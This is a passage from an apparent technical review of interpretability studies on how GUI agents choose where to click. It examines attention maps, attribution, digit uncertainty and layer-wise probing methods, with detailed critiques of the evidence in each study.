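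*What's Missing in Screen-to-Action?* (2026) presents a similar format, in which the agent describes the location, function and use of relevant elements before it acts. In its formula, the action depends on the instruction and these descriptions, and the screenshot affects it only through the descriptions. An agent that worked strictly this way would make its final choice among the written descriptions, so its attention to the screenshot when it clicks would reveal little about that choice. A researcher would learn more by measuring attention to the descriptions.

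Reasoning that sounds like weighing options can also come from training data written in hindsight. *GUI-Libra* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to write the initial training thoughts after showing it the correct action, with the target circled in red on the screenshot. GPT-4.1 was prompted to explain the action in the first person without referring to the answer. *ANCHOR* (2026) fills in missing reasoning for recorded steps by having a model propose several plausible actions, each with a short first-person reason. An agent trained on such text can learn to sound as if it is choosing, so a list of alternatives in its thoughts is weak evidence that it compared them. Those thoughts may still influence the click, since the agent has no answer to look at when it runs.

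### Which parts of the screen support the thought and the click

One experiment comes closer to linking the thought with the screenshot. In *Where Not to Learn*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) used an attribution method, EAGLE, to find the screen regions that support the output of AgentCPM-GUI. EAGLE hides parts of the screenshot and measures how the probability of the output changes, whereas an attention map records attention weights during a normal run.

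The method divides the screenshot into regions, 50 in this study, and scores a set of regions S as

F(S) = Σⱼ p(zⱼ | only S visible) + Σⱼ [1 − p(zⱼ | S hidden)]

where the zⱼ are the tokens of the thought and the action together. A set scores highly if the model can still produce the output from those regions alone and struggles to produce it without them. EAGLE adds regions one at a time to find a small set with a high score.

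Because the sum covers both the thought and the coordinates, the score doesn't show which of them a region supports. One sample output has a 14-word thought about tapping the browser icon, followed by six coordinate digits, so the thought can easily dominate the score. An element the model considered and rejected is also likely to rank low. If showing "Save" makes the model less likely to write "Save As", the score drops, even though the model took the "Save" button into account.

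Chen and colleagues collected 936 single-step click tasks on Android phones and compared four ways of training the model. Their own method penalises the model when the regions that support its output lie outside the target. The other three were ordinary fine-tuning on correct examples, fine-tuning with the area around the target sometimes blurred or masked, and reinforcement learning that rewards good clicks. The overlap column gives the share of tasks in which the attributed region overlapped the target.

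| Training | Correct clicks | Overlap with target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| Blurred or masked surroundings | 86.2% | 84.6% |
| Reward for clicks | 87.7% | 76.9% |
| Penalty for off-target regions | 89.2% | 86.2% |

Rewarding clicks made the model more accurate, but the attributed region fell outside the target more often. The paper's figures imply that about 6% of tasks had a correct click and an off-target region after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with about 12% after the reward training. A model can therefore click the right element while the strongest support for its output is elsewhere on the screen. That support might be a landmark, a heading mentioned in the thought or a rival button, and the overlap figure doesn't distinguish between them.

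The differences are small. All the percentages are multiples of 1/65, which suggests a test set of 65 tasks. If so, each increase in correct clicks from one row to the next is a single task, and the rise from 6% to 12% is a change from four tasks to eight. Chen and colleagues trained each version only once and call the GUI experiment a preliminary proof of concept. They don't claim statistical significance and warn that overlap with the target doesn't prove that the model relied on the target in its decision.

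### The missing measurement

There seems to be no published measurement of a GUI agent's attention while it writes its thought. This measurement matters most for the functional choice in native agents, because the agent usually first names an element in its thought. If attention then peaks on that element when the agent outputs the coordinates, the peak may only reflect a lookup of the name.

To fill this gap, a researcher could measure how much attention goes from each token of the thought, up to the element's name, to "Save", "Save As" and unrelated buttons. The two names begin with the same word, so the text doesn't show which one the model has chosen until it writes "As" or moves on. Attention to both buttons before that point would be consistent with a comparison, but the researcher would still need to test whether it affects the choice. If the model was comparing them, blocking attention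 to "Save" during the thought should change how likely it is to write "As". If blocking had no effect at any token, the model might have chosen before it began the thought, or already gathered what it needed about both buttons while processing the prompt.

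## Attention from the end of the prompt to the last coordinate digit

Lin and colleagues recorded a model's attention at the end of the prompt, where it covered several regions of the screenshot, and at every token of the answer, where it covered only one. They conclude that the model selects its target during prefill and that decoding only refines the coordinates. If they are right, an attention map from the end of the prompt could show the model comparing buttons, while a map from any later token would show it looking up the position of the button it had already chosen. Chauhan and Ilyasov found a later shift in a smaller model, whose attention moved towards the target only after it had written the x coordinate. Neither study establishes when the model commits to a target, partly because both compare attention from tokens with different functions.

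### Several regions, then one

In the main experiment, Qwen3-VL-8B located elements on ScreenSpot-Pro. At step 0, the prefill, the query position is the last token of the prompt. At each later step, it is the newest token of the answer. Lin and colleagues averaged the attention over all layers, then computed its spatial variance and the distance from its centroid to the target.

The variance was high at step 0, fell sharply at step 1 and stayed low. For both correct and wrong clicks, the centroid moved closer to the target between step 0 and step 1. After that, it stayed near the target for correct clicks and well away from it for wrong ones. The researchers report the same pattern for GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, a model trained specifically for GUIs, and on two more benchmarks, OSWorld-G and MMBench-GUI (which covers desktop, phone and web interfaces).

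In the paper's example maps, the bright regions at step 0 often include the target and distractors that look similar or have a related meaning. At step 1, attention narrows to one region, which is sometimes a distractor. This is roughly what the comparison account predicts. But the paper doesn't report how much attention each element receives, so the examples don't show how often the other bright regions are plausible alternatives and how often they are landmarks or attention sinks.

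The timing of the choice is also less clear than the conclusion suggests. If attention covers several candidates at step 0 and one at step 1, the model could have chosen in either pass. It might choose "Save As" in the later layers at the last prompt token, which a map averaged over all layers would hide. Or it might choose while processing the first generated token, which attends to the screenshot again.

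During decoding, the screenshot's keys and values stay the same, but each new token attends to them afresh, as the maps from step 1 onwards show. Lin and colleagues are therefore only partly right to argue that decoding can't correct an earlier mistake because it uses cached representations "without recomputing attention over visual tokens". A later token could still switch from "Save" to "Save As" if the cache holds enough information about both.

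### What the model writes first

When its attention narrows, the model has already started writing a position if the first written token is a digit, such as the 1 in 152, but not if that token is a bracket.

Lin and colleagues don't give their prompt or output format, but their model's output is unlikely to start with a digit. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* lists object-location prompts that ask for coordinates in JSON, a text format that opens with a bracket or brace. In the format Alibaba Cloud documents for GUI automation, the model writes a brief "Action" part and then a tool call, a structured block that specifies the operation. The model that Chauhan and Ilyasov trained begins its output with an opening parenthesis.

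If attention narrowed to one region at a bracket, before the model needed any digit, that would mildly support an early choice. In the format with an "Action" part, the support would be weaker at every step after that part. The model might first write "Click the Save As button", and the low variance at the digits could then come from looking up that name.

### Other reasons for the drop

At the last token of a prompt, the model has to draw on the whole instruction and start the answer, while at the answer's first token, an opening bracket, it mostly has to continue the format. The queries at these two tokens will differ even when there is nothing to choose between. Repeating the measurement on screens with only one plausible element would be a simple control. If the variance fell just as much there, the drop would be weak evidence of a choice between candidates.

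The way the variance is computed could also contribute, because Lin and colleagues don't mention rescaling the weights so that the image's share adds up to 1. Without that step, the variance falls whenever the token gives less attention to the image. Take the earlier one-dimensional screen, with "Save" at 0.1, "Save As" at 0.9 and the image's attention split evenly between them. If the image receives half of the token's total attention, the unscaled formula gives a variance of 0.11. If it receives a tenth, the variance is 0.036, although the split between the buttons hasn't changed. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because a shift of attention from the image to text would also move the unscaled centroid towards the corner where the coordinates start. That would usually take it further from the target, but the measured centroid moved closer.

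The attention gap between correct and wrong clicks is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two groups are defined by the outcome. Suppose attention at the end of the prompt favours the wrong button on 40 of 100 screens, and decoding corrects 15 of these. Those 15 screens join the correct group, while the other 25 form the wrong group and their attention stays off target to the end. A plot of the two groups would show a lasting gap even though decoding had corrected more than a third of the early mistakes. To measure how often decoding corrects a mistake, a researcher would have to group the screens by the region with the most attention at step 0 and count how many clicks land somewhere else.

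It is also unclear when the gap opens. In the paper's main text, the two groups diverge after step 1, but in its appendix, wrong clicks are already misaligned at step 0. A gap at step 0 would fit an early choice much better than a later one would.

In an appendix, Lin and colleagues accept that variance and centroid describe how attention is distributed and don't directly measure which target the model has selected. They add that regions unrelated to the target can receive high attention. They treat attention as a rough signal that should include the right region, and claim only that the two measures reveal a selection signal that develops during prefill. That claim is much weaker than the paper's statement that selection is complete by the end of prefill.

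Their explanation of wrong clicks also supports this. They write that the early attention rarely settles on a wrong region alone and usually gives the right one a substantial share, so correct and wrong cases differ in how attention is divided among the candidates. If so, the model has narrowed the options by the end of the prompt but hasn't necessarily chosen. They also argue that the right region is still a candidate because the centroid's distance from the target stays bounded when the click is wrong. That argument doesn't work, because a map spread evenly over the whole screen has its centroid in the middle, and no target can be more than half a diagonal away from it.

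### A second prefill

Lin and colleagues also built a method, Re-Prefill, on their interpretation. It gives the model a second pass over its input before it generates any output, guided by the patches that received high attention in the first pass. If those patches are the candidates, pointing the model back to them should help it choose.

The method needs no training and has four steps:

1. The model runs an ordinary prefill, and the method records the attention from the last prompt token in every layer, averaged over heads.
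2. The method selects patches that receive high attention in enough layers. It pools the weights from all layers and patches, sets a threshold τ that 80% of them fall below, and keeps a patch if its weight exceeds τ in at least 10% of the layers.
3. The model processes a second copy of the system prompt, screenshot and instruction, which can attend to results from the first pass. In the first three layers, it can attend to all of them. From the fourth layer on, it can attend only to the selected patches and the instruction.
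4. The model writes the coordinates, drawing on the results of the first pass and on the new screenshot tokens from the second.

The selected patches cover much more of the screenshot than a few buttons would. In a model with 36 layers, a patch is selected if it has a high weight in at least four layers. A fifth of all weights lie above the threshold, so the average patch has a high weight in 7.2 layers. A rejected patch has at most 3 such layers and a selected one at most 36, so if k is the selected share, then 36k + 3(1 − k) ≥ 7.2, and k is at least 12.7%. The average target on ScreenSpot-Pro covers 0.07% of the screenshot, so the selected area is at least 180 times as large.

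Re-Prefill raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro from 65.8% to 70.1%, and it improved the three other models Lin and colleagues tested by 2.1 to 2.5 points. They also tried three variants on Qwen3-VL-8B to find out which part of the method matters.

| What happens before the model writes | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prefill | 65.8% | |
| The first pass's screenshot tokens are added again, with no second pass | 66.0% | 0.2 |
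| Second pass guided by randomly chosen patches | 69.1% | 3.3 |
| Second pass guided by all patches | 69.4% | 3.6 |
| Second pass guided by the attended patches | 70.1% | 4.3 |

Random patches produced about three quarters of the gain. Choosing the attended patches added 1.0 point (about 16 tasks) over random patches and 0.7 points (about 11 tasks) over using all patches. The paper gives no margin of error for these differences. Lin and colleagues say that the second pass accounts for most of the improvement and that selection makes it more effective, because using all patches dilutes the signal and random ones misdirect it. They also tried twenty combinations of the two selection thresholds. Accuracy ranged from 69.2% to 70.1%, so the worst combination was barely better than choosing patches at random.

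A second pass would plausibly help whichever patches guide it. In the first pass, the screenshot tokens can't attend to the instruction because it comes after them. In the second pass, the new screenshot tokens can attend to the first copy of the instruction, so the vector for "Save As" can depend on what the user wants. The paper doesn't include a variant in which the later layers keep the instruction but no patches, which would show how much of the gain comes from this access to the instruction.

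The accuracy figures for both the baseline and Re-Prefill also include a zoom step, in which the system crops a square around the first prediction, enlarges it twofold and runs the model again. The researchers left out this step on ScreenSpot-V2, an easier benchmark with smaller images, where Re-Prefill raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 93.6% to 94.7%.

Re-Prefill is therefore good evidence that clicks depend on how well the model has processed the screen before it starts writing. Nearly every account of the click predicts this, including one in which the model makes its final choice as it writes the coordinate digits. Only the difference between attended and random patches, which is about one point, bears on the candidates.

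### A model whose attention shifts later

Chauhan and Ilyasov measured attention in Qwen2-VL-2B after training it on 1,200 steps from Android in the Wild, whose instructions are goals. The model receives a screenshot and a goal and outputs only "(x, y)", without writing any reasoning first, so it makes both the functional and the referential choice internally.

The study was mainly about how best to tell the model which type of action to take, such as a click, a scroll or typing. One version, the additive model, receives the type as a learned vector added to its text tokens. A flat baseline isn't told the type at all. The attention test used 120 screens and a single training run, with attention averaged over the heads of one layer three quarters of the way through the network. The model was given the correct answer token by token in place of its own output, a procedure called teacher forcing.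 The test measured the share of attention within the image that fell within 0.10 of the target, with the screen's width and height each scaled to 1.

| Query position | What the model predicts there | Share near the target, additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | The opening parenthesis | 4.0% |
| Opening parenthesis | The first digit of x | 3.9% |
| Token before y | The first digit of y | 11.1% |
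| Attention spread evenly over the image | | 2.6% |

The opening parenthesis is the first token of the answer, so it corresponds to step 1 in the other study, where attention had already narrowed. Here, the share of attention near the target didn't rise until y, even though the model was about to write x at the parenthesis. The cropping method MVP likewise found the target most often when it used the attention map from the comma between the two coordinates.

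The two results don't strictly contradict each other. Attention can contract onto a wrong button or an attention sink, which lowers the variance without adding attention near the target. The additive model landed within 0.10 of the target on only about 36% of these screens, so many of its attention maps may have been concentrated elsewhere. The model may also look up x in other layers, or in a few heads that the average hides. Chauhan and Ilyasov say the studies aren't directly comparable, because they supplied the correct answer and measured attention at the answer tokens. The studies also used different models, screens and measures.

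Supplying the answer matters most for the highest figure in the table. When the model predicts y, the correct x is already in the text, and x alone narrows the target to a column. If the model attended evenly to a thin vertical strip at that x, about 20% of its attention would fall near the target, since a fifth of the strip's length lies within 0.10 of it. If it gave half of its attention to the strip and spread the rest evenly over the screen, the share would be 11%. Attending to the correct column could therefore produce an increase of the observed size without any information about the row.

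As a check, the researchers let the model write its own x, and the share was 9.2%. They conclude that supplying the coordinate didn't cause the increase. But an x the model writes itself also points to a column, so this check doesn't rule out the simpler explanation.

Giving the model the wrong action type is a better test. One version labelled a click as a typing action, and another swapped clicks and scrolls. The x coordinate in the text was still correct, but the share of attention near the target fell from 11.1% to 6.4% and 4.9%. Attention at that token therefore depends on the action type as well as the x coordinate. Clicks also became less accurate. In a larger test with five training runs, the additive model came within 0.10 of the target in 27.5% of cases with the right type, and in 5.4% and 9.9% with the wrong ones.

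At the last token of the prompt, the same interventions lowered the share only from 4.0% to 3.6% and 3.5%, even though they ruined most of the clicks. At least in this layer and by this measure, someone who looked only at the usual attention map from the end of the prompt could easily have missed that the model would now click elsewhere.

The flat baseline suggests that attention near the target is not a reliable sign of a good choice. At the token before y, it had 11.7% of its attention near the target, slightly more than the additive model. But it came within 0.10 of the target on 31 screens (25.8%), while the additive model did so on 43 of the same screens (35.8%).

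The supplied x may hide part of the reason. The training data included typing actions, all recorded at (0, 0), and these pulled the baseline's clicks to the left. In the run for which Chauhan and Ilyasov logged predictions, its clicks were on average a tenth of the screen's width too far left. Supplying the correct x removed that error before they measured attention at y. With its own x, the baseline's share dropped to 8.6%, a larger fall than the additive model's. The baseline may have been about as good as the additive model at finding an element's row, but worse at writing its column.

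### How the digits could divide the choice

If attention increases at the y coordinate, the model may have chosen its button long before and only now need the row, or it may not have chosen the row until then. Whether it can delay that choice depends on the layout.

If "Save" is at x = 152 and "Save As" is at x = 848, their x-coordinates differ in the first digit, so the model has to choose between them by the time it outputs that digit.

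Suppose "Save" is at (152, 300) and "Save As" is at (152, 700). Both answers begin with 152, so the model can write the x coordinate without having chosen between them. It must choose by the first digit of y, which is 3 or 7. If it had already chosen, its attention would probably peak at one button while it wrote x. Its attention could instead cover both buttons during x and narrow only at y if it was leaving the choice open. In that case, the token at which attention narrows would depend on whether the buttons were side by side or one above the other.

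Writing the position in digits could even change which button the model clicks. If the screen also had an "Export" button at (848, 300), a model that hadn't committed to one button might give "Save" a probability of 0.3, "Save As" 0.3 and "Export" 0.4. The positions of "Save" and "Save As" both begin with 1, so that digit would have a probability of 0.6, and 8 would have only 0.4. A model that always writes the most probable token would write 1 and end up clicking "Save" or "Save As", even though "Export" was the most probable button. Had it committed to "Export" during prefill, it would have given the digit 8 a probability close to 1.

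A researcher could test whether the choice is complete before the first digit by moving the same buttons around the screen. If it is, it shouldn't matter much which buttons share a column. The researcher could also force the first digit to be 8 when the model was about to write 1. If the model then wrote the rest of the coordinates for "Export", it may have kept that button as an alternative or found it again by attending to the screenshot. If it followed the 8 with digits that matched no element, it probably hadn't kept a usable alternative.

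This kind of staging only arises in models that write positions digit by digit. *Hi-Token* (2026) makes the order explicit, with separate tokens for the hundreds, tens and ones of each axis, and notes that some other models write a whole coordinate as a single location token. *PixelOne* (2026) writes no digits. It scores every visual token, takes the highest and then picks a pixel inside that token's 32 × 32 square, all in one forward pass. It therefore compares all the buttons on the screen in the same step, wherever they are.

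### Where the digits are uncertain

Digit probabilities give some evidence of how open the choice still is when the model starts writing a position. In *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) computed the entropy of the model's predictions at each digit and tested how well it separated correct clicks from wrong ones. They report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct click has lower entropy than a randomly chosen wrong one (chance is 0.5). Averaged over several GUI agents, the AUROC was 0.82 for the hundreds digit, 0.77 for the tens and 0.65 for the units.

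Uncertainty about the hundreds digit is much more strongly associated with wrong clicks than uncertainty about the units digit. Li and colleagues explain that an error of one in the hundreds digit moves the click by 100 units and may put it on a neighbouring element, while an error in the units digit usually leaves it inside the same target. They propose a confidence score that weights the hundreds, tens and units digits in the ratio 100:10:1. Across their three main agents, the score's average AUROC was 0.851, compared with 0.847 for the hundreds digit alone.

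Wrong clicks tend to come with an uncertain hundreds digit, which doesn't fit easily with the idea that decoding only refines a position within a region chosen earlier. If a model had chosen the wrong region during prefill, it should usually write the wrong hundreds digit with confidence. Prefill may have narrowed the options without selecting one. The variance measurements can't show whether this happened, because Lin and colleagues report variance for all clicks together. Measuring it separately for wrong clicks, at the token that predicts the first digit, would show whether attention was still spread out there.

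The importance of each digit also depends on the target's position. For EvoCUA-8B, the researchers selected 619 ScreenSpot-Pro tasks in which the click and the centre of the target fell in the same block of hundreds. The tens digit was the most informative in these tasks, with an AUROC of 0.81 compared with 0.75 for the hundreds digit. The same was true in 11 of the 14 combinations of agent and benchmark. This would fit a model choosing between candidates at the first digit where their coordinates differ, as in the example with the buttons. But targets on ScreenSpot-Pro are tiny, so a model that has found the right button can also miss it by getting the tens digit wrong.

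A model can also be uncertain about a digit without weighing two buttons against each other. In one wrong click by EvoCUA-8B in the statistics program Stata, the hundreds digit had an entropy of 2.06 nats, whereas a tie between two buttons would give 0.69. Li and colleagues describe five candidates 100 pixels apart, but even five equally likely digits would give only 1.61, so the model must have spread its probability over more than five digits and seems to have had little idea where to click. A model may also hesitate between 4 and 5 for the hundreds digit because a single wide button extends from 480 to 520, and click the right element either way.

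### The Peak Sharpness Score and rival positions

*Understanding GUI Agent Localization Biases through Logit Sharpness* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed an earlier measure of the shape of this uncertainty, the Peak Sharpness Score. It is meant to be high when the model's scores for the possible digits form one clear peak and low when they are flat or ambiguous. The measure relies on the order of digits. A model that scores 6 highest should also give fairly high scores to 5 and 7, which stand for nearby places, and low scores to 1 or 9. Tao, Wang and colleagues found that this pattern often breaks down when the model clicks the wrong icon or an empty spot.

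The score uses the digit that matters most for the position, such as the 7 in 0.71. Let v₀ to v₉ be the model's scores for the ten digits, and let m be the highest of them. If the peak is at any digit from 1 to 8, the method takes the average slope on each side of it, weights each slope by the number of steps on that side, and multiplies the result by m and a constant of 4.5. The average slope from digit 0 up to the peak is the sum of all the small steps divided by their number, and in that sum every score in between cancels out. The same happens on the other side. The formula printed in the paper therefore reduces to

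PSS = m × (m − (v₀ + v₉) / 2)

The Peak Sharpness Score then depends only on the peak, m, and the scores for the digits 0 and 9. Suppose the buttons are at x = 152 and x = 848, and the digit 1 has a score of 1 while all others have 0. The Peak Sharpness Score is 1. If the score for 8 rises to 0.9, the model is close to choosing the other button, but the Peak Sharpness Score is still 1. If the scores are first converted to probabilities, a high score for 8 lowers m and therefore the result. But an equally high score for 2, which wouldn't suggest the other button, would lower the result by the same amount, so the formula still couldn't show that the model was undecided between opposite sides of the screen.

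On ScreenSpot, the average score for two small GUI models was highest for correct clicks, lower for near misses and lowest for other errors. The averages were 0.52, 0.43 and 0.25 for UGround-V1-2B, and 0.59, 0.54 and 0.40 for ShowUI-2B. Tao and colleagues conclude that in a near miss, the model has usually identified the right element and only misjudged its position. However, the individual scores overlap heavily, with standard deviations of about 0.3, and the three averages were almost the same for the general model Qwen2-VL-7B (0.34, 0.34 and 0.32).

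ScreenSpot marks only the target, so these figures don't distinguish clicks on another element from clicks on nothing in particular. In another test, Tao and colleagues placed icons at random on a desktop background and recorded each one's position, so they could tell clicks near another icon from clicks near none. They reported that perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model was about the tokens it wrote, was 1.12 for correct clicks, 1.17 for near misses, 1.30 for clicks near another icon and 1.33 for clicks near none. The model was less certain when it clicked in the wrong place, but about equally uncertain whether or not another icon was nearby.

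## Candidates inside the layers before the click is written

A model could compare several buttons and settle on one within a single pass through its layers, before it writes anything. Lin and colleagues found attention contracting at the first generated token, but they averaged their maps over all layers, so the maps can't show the order of events inside a pass. *One Forward Beats Two* examines the layers of Qwen3-VL-4B one at a time and finds that the target stands out in the middle layers but rarely in the last. Using other tools, Neo and colleagues found that UI-TARS 1.5 often clicked the wrong place even though its middle layers held the right one. Neither of the last two studies shows a model comparing two buttons.

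### Reading one pass layer by layer

Each layer adds its result to the vector at every position, so layer 20 works with whatever the earlier layers have gathered there. Its attention map is computed after theirs, but before the model has written a token.

Information also moves between positions, but only to later tokens and higher layers. If information about the × button is added at the word "search" in layer 20, later tokens can attend to it from layer 21 onwards. No other token can attend to information added in the last layer, because no layer follows it.

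*One Forward Beats Two* makes one map per layer by averaging the queries of all the instruction's tokens and matching the average against the keys of the visual tokens. No token in the model uses this averaged query, so the map shows which patches match the instruction as a whole and may differ from the attention of any single word. The paper then keeps the brightest 10% of patches in each map and joins them into connected regions. It scores each region by its total brightness multiplied by its number of patches to the power of 0.7, which favours large regions. It then picks the highest-scoring regions and draws a rectangle around each, as for top-k recall.

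On average across four benchmarks, the top region covered the target in up to 69.0% of cases in layers 19 to 23, but in only 14.0% at the last of the model's 36 layers. With five regions per screenshot, coverage at the best layer rose to 93.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro and 85.1% on UI-Vision, but only 53.1% and 24.9% of the clicks on those benchmarks were correct. The paper calls this difference the region-to-point gap and concludes that the model often finds the right region but can't reliably turn it into a precise click.

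### Why a shortlist isn't a comparison

The five regions nearly always include the target, which makes them useful to a system that needs to zoom in on the right part of the screen. By themselves, they don't show that the model was weighing several elements, because the procedure keeps a tenth of the patches however concentrated the attention is. A 3840 × 2160 screenshot at full size has 8,160 visual tokens, so the procedure keeps 816 of them, while the average ScreenSpot-Pro target covers fewer than six. If the model gave nearly all its attention to "Save As", the procedure would still keep some 800 other patches and group them into regions.

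A region can also contain several candidates. The method built on this analysis extends the rectangle around each region on every side by 30% of its longer side. A toolbar-shaped region 20 patches wide and 2 high grows to 32 by 14, about eleven times its original area. The paper doesn't make clear whether the coverage figures include this margin, but even without it, "Save" and "Save As" could easily share a rectangle. The map would then count as covering the target even if the model had located only the toolbar.

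Coverage also exceeds accuracy partly because it allows five guesses, while accuracy allows one. On ScreenSpot-Pro, 93.5% coverage and 53.1% accuracy imply that the model clicked correctly on between 50% and 57% of the screens where the five regions covered the target. Picking one of the five at random would succeed at most 20% of the time, so something in the model favours the right region. It could do so without comparing the five, since the strongest region may have matched the instruction best from the start.

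The paper doesn't report where the wrong clicks landed. If most landed just outside the target, the model chose the right element but pointed badly, as the paper's name for the gap implies. If they landed in one of the other four regions, it probably chose another element. Some of the paper's examples suggest wrong choices. In one, the click starts on a nearby distractor and moves to the target after the researchers strengthen attention to the target's region. The improved model's remaining failures include some on dense professional interfaces where several regions partly match the instruction.

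### Where the information may go after the middle layers

The paper interprets the fall from 69.0% to 14.0% as a sign that evidence fades before the model can use it. The last-layer figure is poor support for this because it comes from the instruction tokens. When the model writes the click's coordinates, it can use what those tokens held before the last layer but not the last layer's output at them, so the click would be the same whether or not their last-layer map covered the target. This problem doesn't apply to a last-layer map from the final token of the prompt, because the model uses that token's output to write the first token of its answer.

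Attention sinks could explain some of the decline before the last layer. In the same model, Qwen3-VL-4B, Zhang and colleagues found that sinks were strongest at layer 29, where about five patches held 73% of the attention within a photograph. The patch with the most attention was never on the object in question at that layer, but it was on the object in 82% of images at the best layer. When the researchers removed the sinks' influence, 98% of the answers stayed the same, so the model had not lost the information about the object.

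However, the scoring rule in *One Forward Beats Two* partly guards against sinks. A single-patch sink with 15% of the attention scores 0.15, while a region of 20 patches that share 5% of it scores 0.41. Sinks also can't account for the 14.0%, because they nearly vanish in the last layer of this model.

Attention to the target could also drop because the text tokens have already received the relevant information about it. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, traced such a transfer in models that answer questions about images. General features of the image reached the question's tokens in the lower layers, details of the relevant objects followed in the middle layers, and the combined result went to the last position in the higher layers. A map of the instruction's attention would therefore highlight the target in the middle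 layers but not in later ones, even if the model still had the information.

Blocking attention tests this more directly. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) stopped a 64-layer model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, from attending to the image from a chosen layer onwards. When the model answered counting questions directly, blocking the question's tokens from the image did not reduce accuracy if the block began at about layer 44 or later, or at about layer 24 or later for photographs. Blocking the tokens that wrote the answer did not reduce accuracy at any layer. But when the model reasoned in writing first, it still needed the image while writing. A count is much easier to carry in a few text tokens than a precise position, so a click may depend on the screenshot for longer.

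The role of the late layers in determining positions seems to vary by model. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, asked models to draw boxes around objects in photographs and blocked attention to the object's patches in groups of four layers. In two LLaVA models, blocking it in the later layers did little harm. In InternVL3.5-8B, blocking it in the middle to later layers did the most harm. InternVL3.5-8B is probably the better guide to the GUI result, because its language model, Qwen3-8B, is from the same family as the one in Qwen3-VL-4B.

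The last layers of Qwen3-VL-4B also seem to do a different job, writing the coordinate digits. In *Readout ≠ Recovery*, Juanico (2026) ranked the 2,560 numbers in the model's internal vector by how much they contributed to those digits. He then raised any value below −0.5 in the top half to −0.5, one layer at a time, while the model wrote a box around an object. This did no harm up to layer 24. From layer 32 to layer 35 it did more harm than treating a random half the same way, and at layer 34 it cut the share of objects the model located from 59% to 41%. Treating all 2,560 numbers this way at layer 34 lowered that share by less than half a point. The damage therefore seems to come from upsetting the balance between the two halves, so the experiment can't show that the top half alone stores the coordinates. It suggests that the model forms the digits about ten layers after the target stands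 out most clearly in the attention map.

### Strengthening the bright region

*One Forward Beats Two* also tests whether the bright region affects the click. Before the softmax, the researchers add 5.5 to the attention scores of patches in the region and subtract 5.5 from those of all other patches. As a control, they do the same with an equal number of randomly chosen patches. Strengthening the region raised accuracy on all four benchmarks, by up to 2.2 points. Strengthening random patches helped little at best and lowered accuracy by up to 1.1 points.

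This change leaves almost no attention for the rest of the screen in the layers it affects. If two patches start with equal scores and only one is in the region, the one in the region ends up with e¹¹, or about 60,000, times the weight of the other. In the earlier example, with scores of 2 for "Save As", 1 for "Save" and 0 for the margin, strengthening "Save As" would reduce the weight on "Save" from 0.24 to 0.000006.

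The effects are small for such a strong intervention. The control is especially informative because random patches will usually leave out most of a small target. If the model depended on attending to the target in the affected layers, pushing attention away from it that forcefully should ruin most clicks. Accuracy fell by at most 1.1 points, so the model must have had the position from other layers or from the text tokens, unless the random patches, scattered over the whole screen, preserved a coarse view of it. A better control would be a single block of patches in the wrong place, ideally around a plausible rival to the target.

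The region also comes from the model's own map, so it isn't always around the target. Some clicks probably improved because the region was right and others got worse because it was wrong, but the paper reports only the net change. The result is still evidence that attention to a region can influence the click. It fits equally well with a model that weighs buttons against each other and with one that has already chosen a button and needs to look up its position.

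The paper's trained system, InnerZoom, takes up to three regions from layer 19 and feeds visual detail from them back in at layers 20, 23, 26 and 29. On four benchmarks, it scored 3.6 to 6.4 points higher than a model trained the same way without this mechanism. This is consistent with the late layers lacking something. But InnerZoom also adds about 180 million trainable parameters and uses finer visual features, taken from before the adapter merges patches, so the gain can't be attributed only to keeping the regions available.

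### Three tools besides attention

Attention shows where a token gathers information from, but not what it does with it. Three other tools examine or alter the vectors themselves.

The logit lens converts the vector at an intermediate layer into a prediction, as if the model stopped there. It applies the model's final normalisation and its output matrix W to the vector h at layer l:

p⁽ˡ⁾ = softmax(W · norm(h⁽ˡ⁾))

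Suppose "Save" is at x = 152 and "Save As" at x = 848. Just before the model writes the first digit, the logit lens gives a probability for 1 and for 8 at every layer. If both were high in layer 20 and only the 8 remained high by layer 25, the model would seem to have had both buttons as candidates. If neither was high in layer 20, that would prove little, because middle layers can hold a position in a form that the output matrix can't decode.

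A linear probe gets around this with a simple formula, such as x = w·h + b, that predicts a position from the vector. The researcher fits the formula to vectors recorded from many runs and tests it on other runs. Accurate predictions show that the vector contains the information, but the model may not use it. If the probe fails, the model may still store the information in a non-linear form, as *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out in a study of a particle-physics network.

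Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in one of its components. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) defines it as running the model on two inputs, copying one component's output from the second run into the first, and measuring how the model's output changes. A researcher could pair one screenshot with two instructions, "overwrite this file" and "keep the old version", and copy the vector at the last prompt token from the second run into the first, one layer at a time. If the copy from layer 15 left the click on "Save" and the copy from layer 22 moved it to "Save As", the information that decides between them would have reached that token between those layers.

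### One square and a click that lands too low

Neo and colleagues applied all three tools to the 7-billion-parameter UI-TARS 1.5. Each image was a plain grey field of 476 × 476 pixels with one coloured square, 28 pixels wide, that filled exactly one visual token. The instruction was to click on the square, for example "Click on the blue square." Five colours in each of the 17 × 17 positions made 1,445 images. A click counted as correct if it landed in the square.

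| Where the click landed | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In the square | 413 | 28.6% |
| One patch below | 837 | 57.9% |
| Two patches below | 76 | 5.3% |
| Elsewhere | 119 | 8.2% |

By these counts the model missed 71.4% of the time, although the paper's abstract gives approximately 50%. The task also seems unusually hard for this model, which has an accuracy of 91.6% on the real screenshots of ScreenSpot-V2, according to *One Forward Beats Two*. Many real buttons are tall enough to absorb some of a 28-pixel error, and the model may also behave differently on a nearly empty image.

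The logit lens showed that the probability of the digit the model would write became high only in the last two layers. This also happened for wrong digits, so the model's final confidence didn't indicate whether the click was right. Despite the late rise, the model may have chosen the position earlier and held it in another form in the middle layers.

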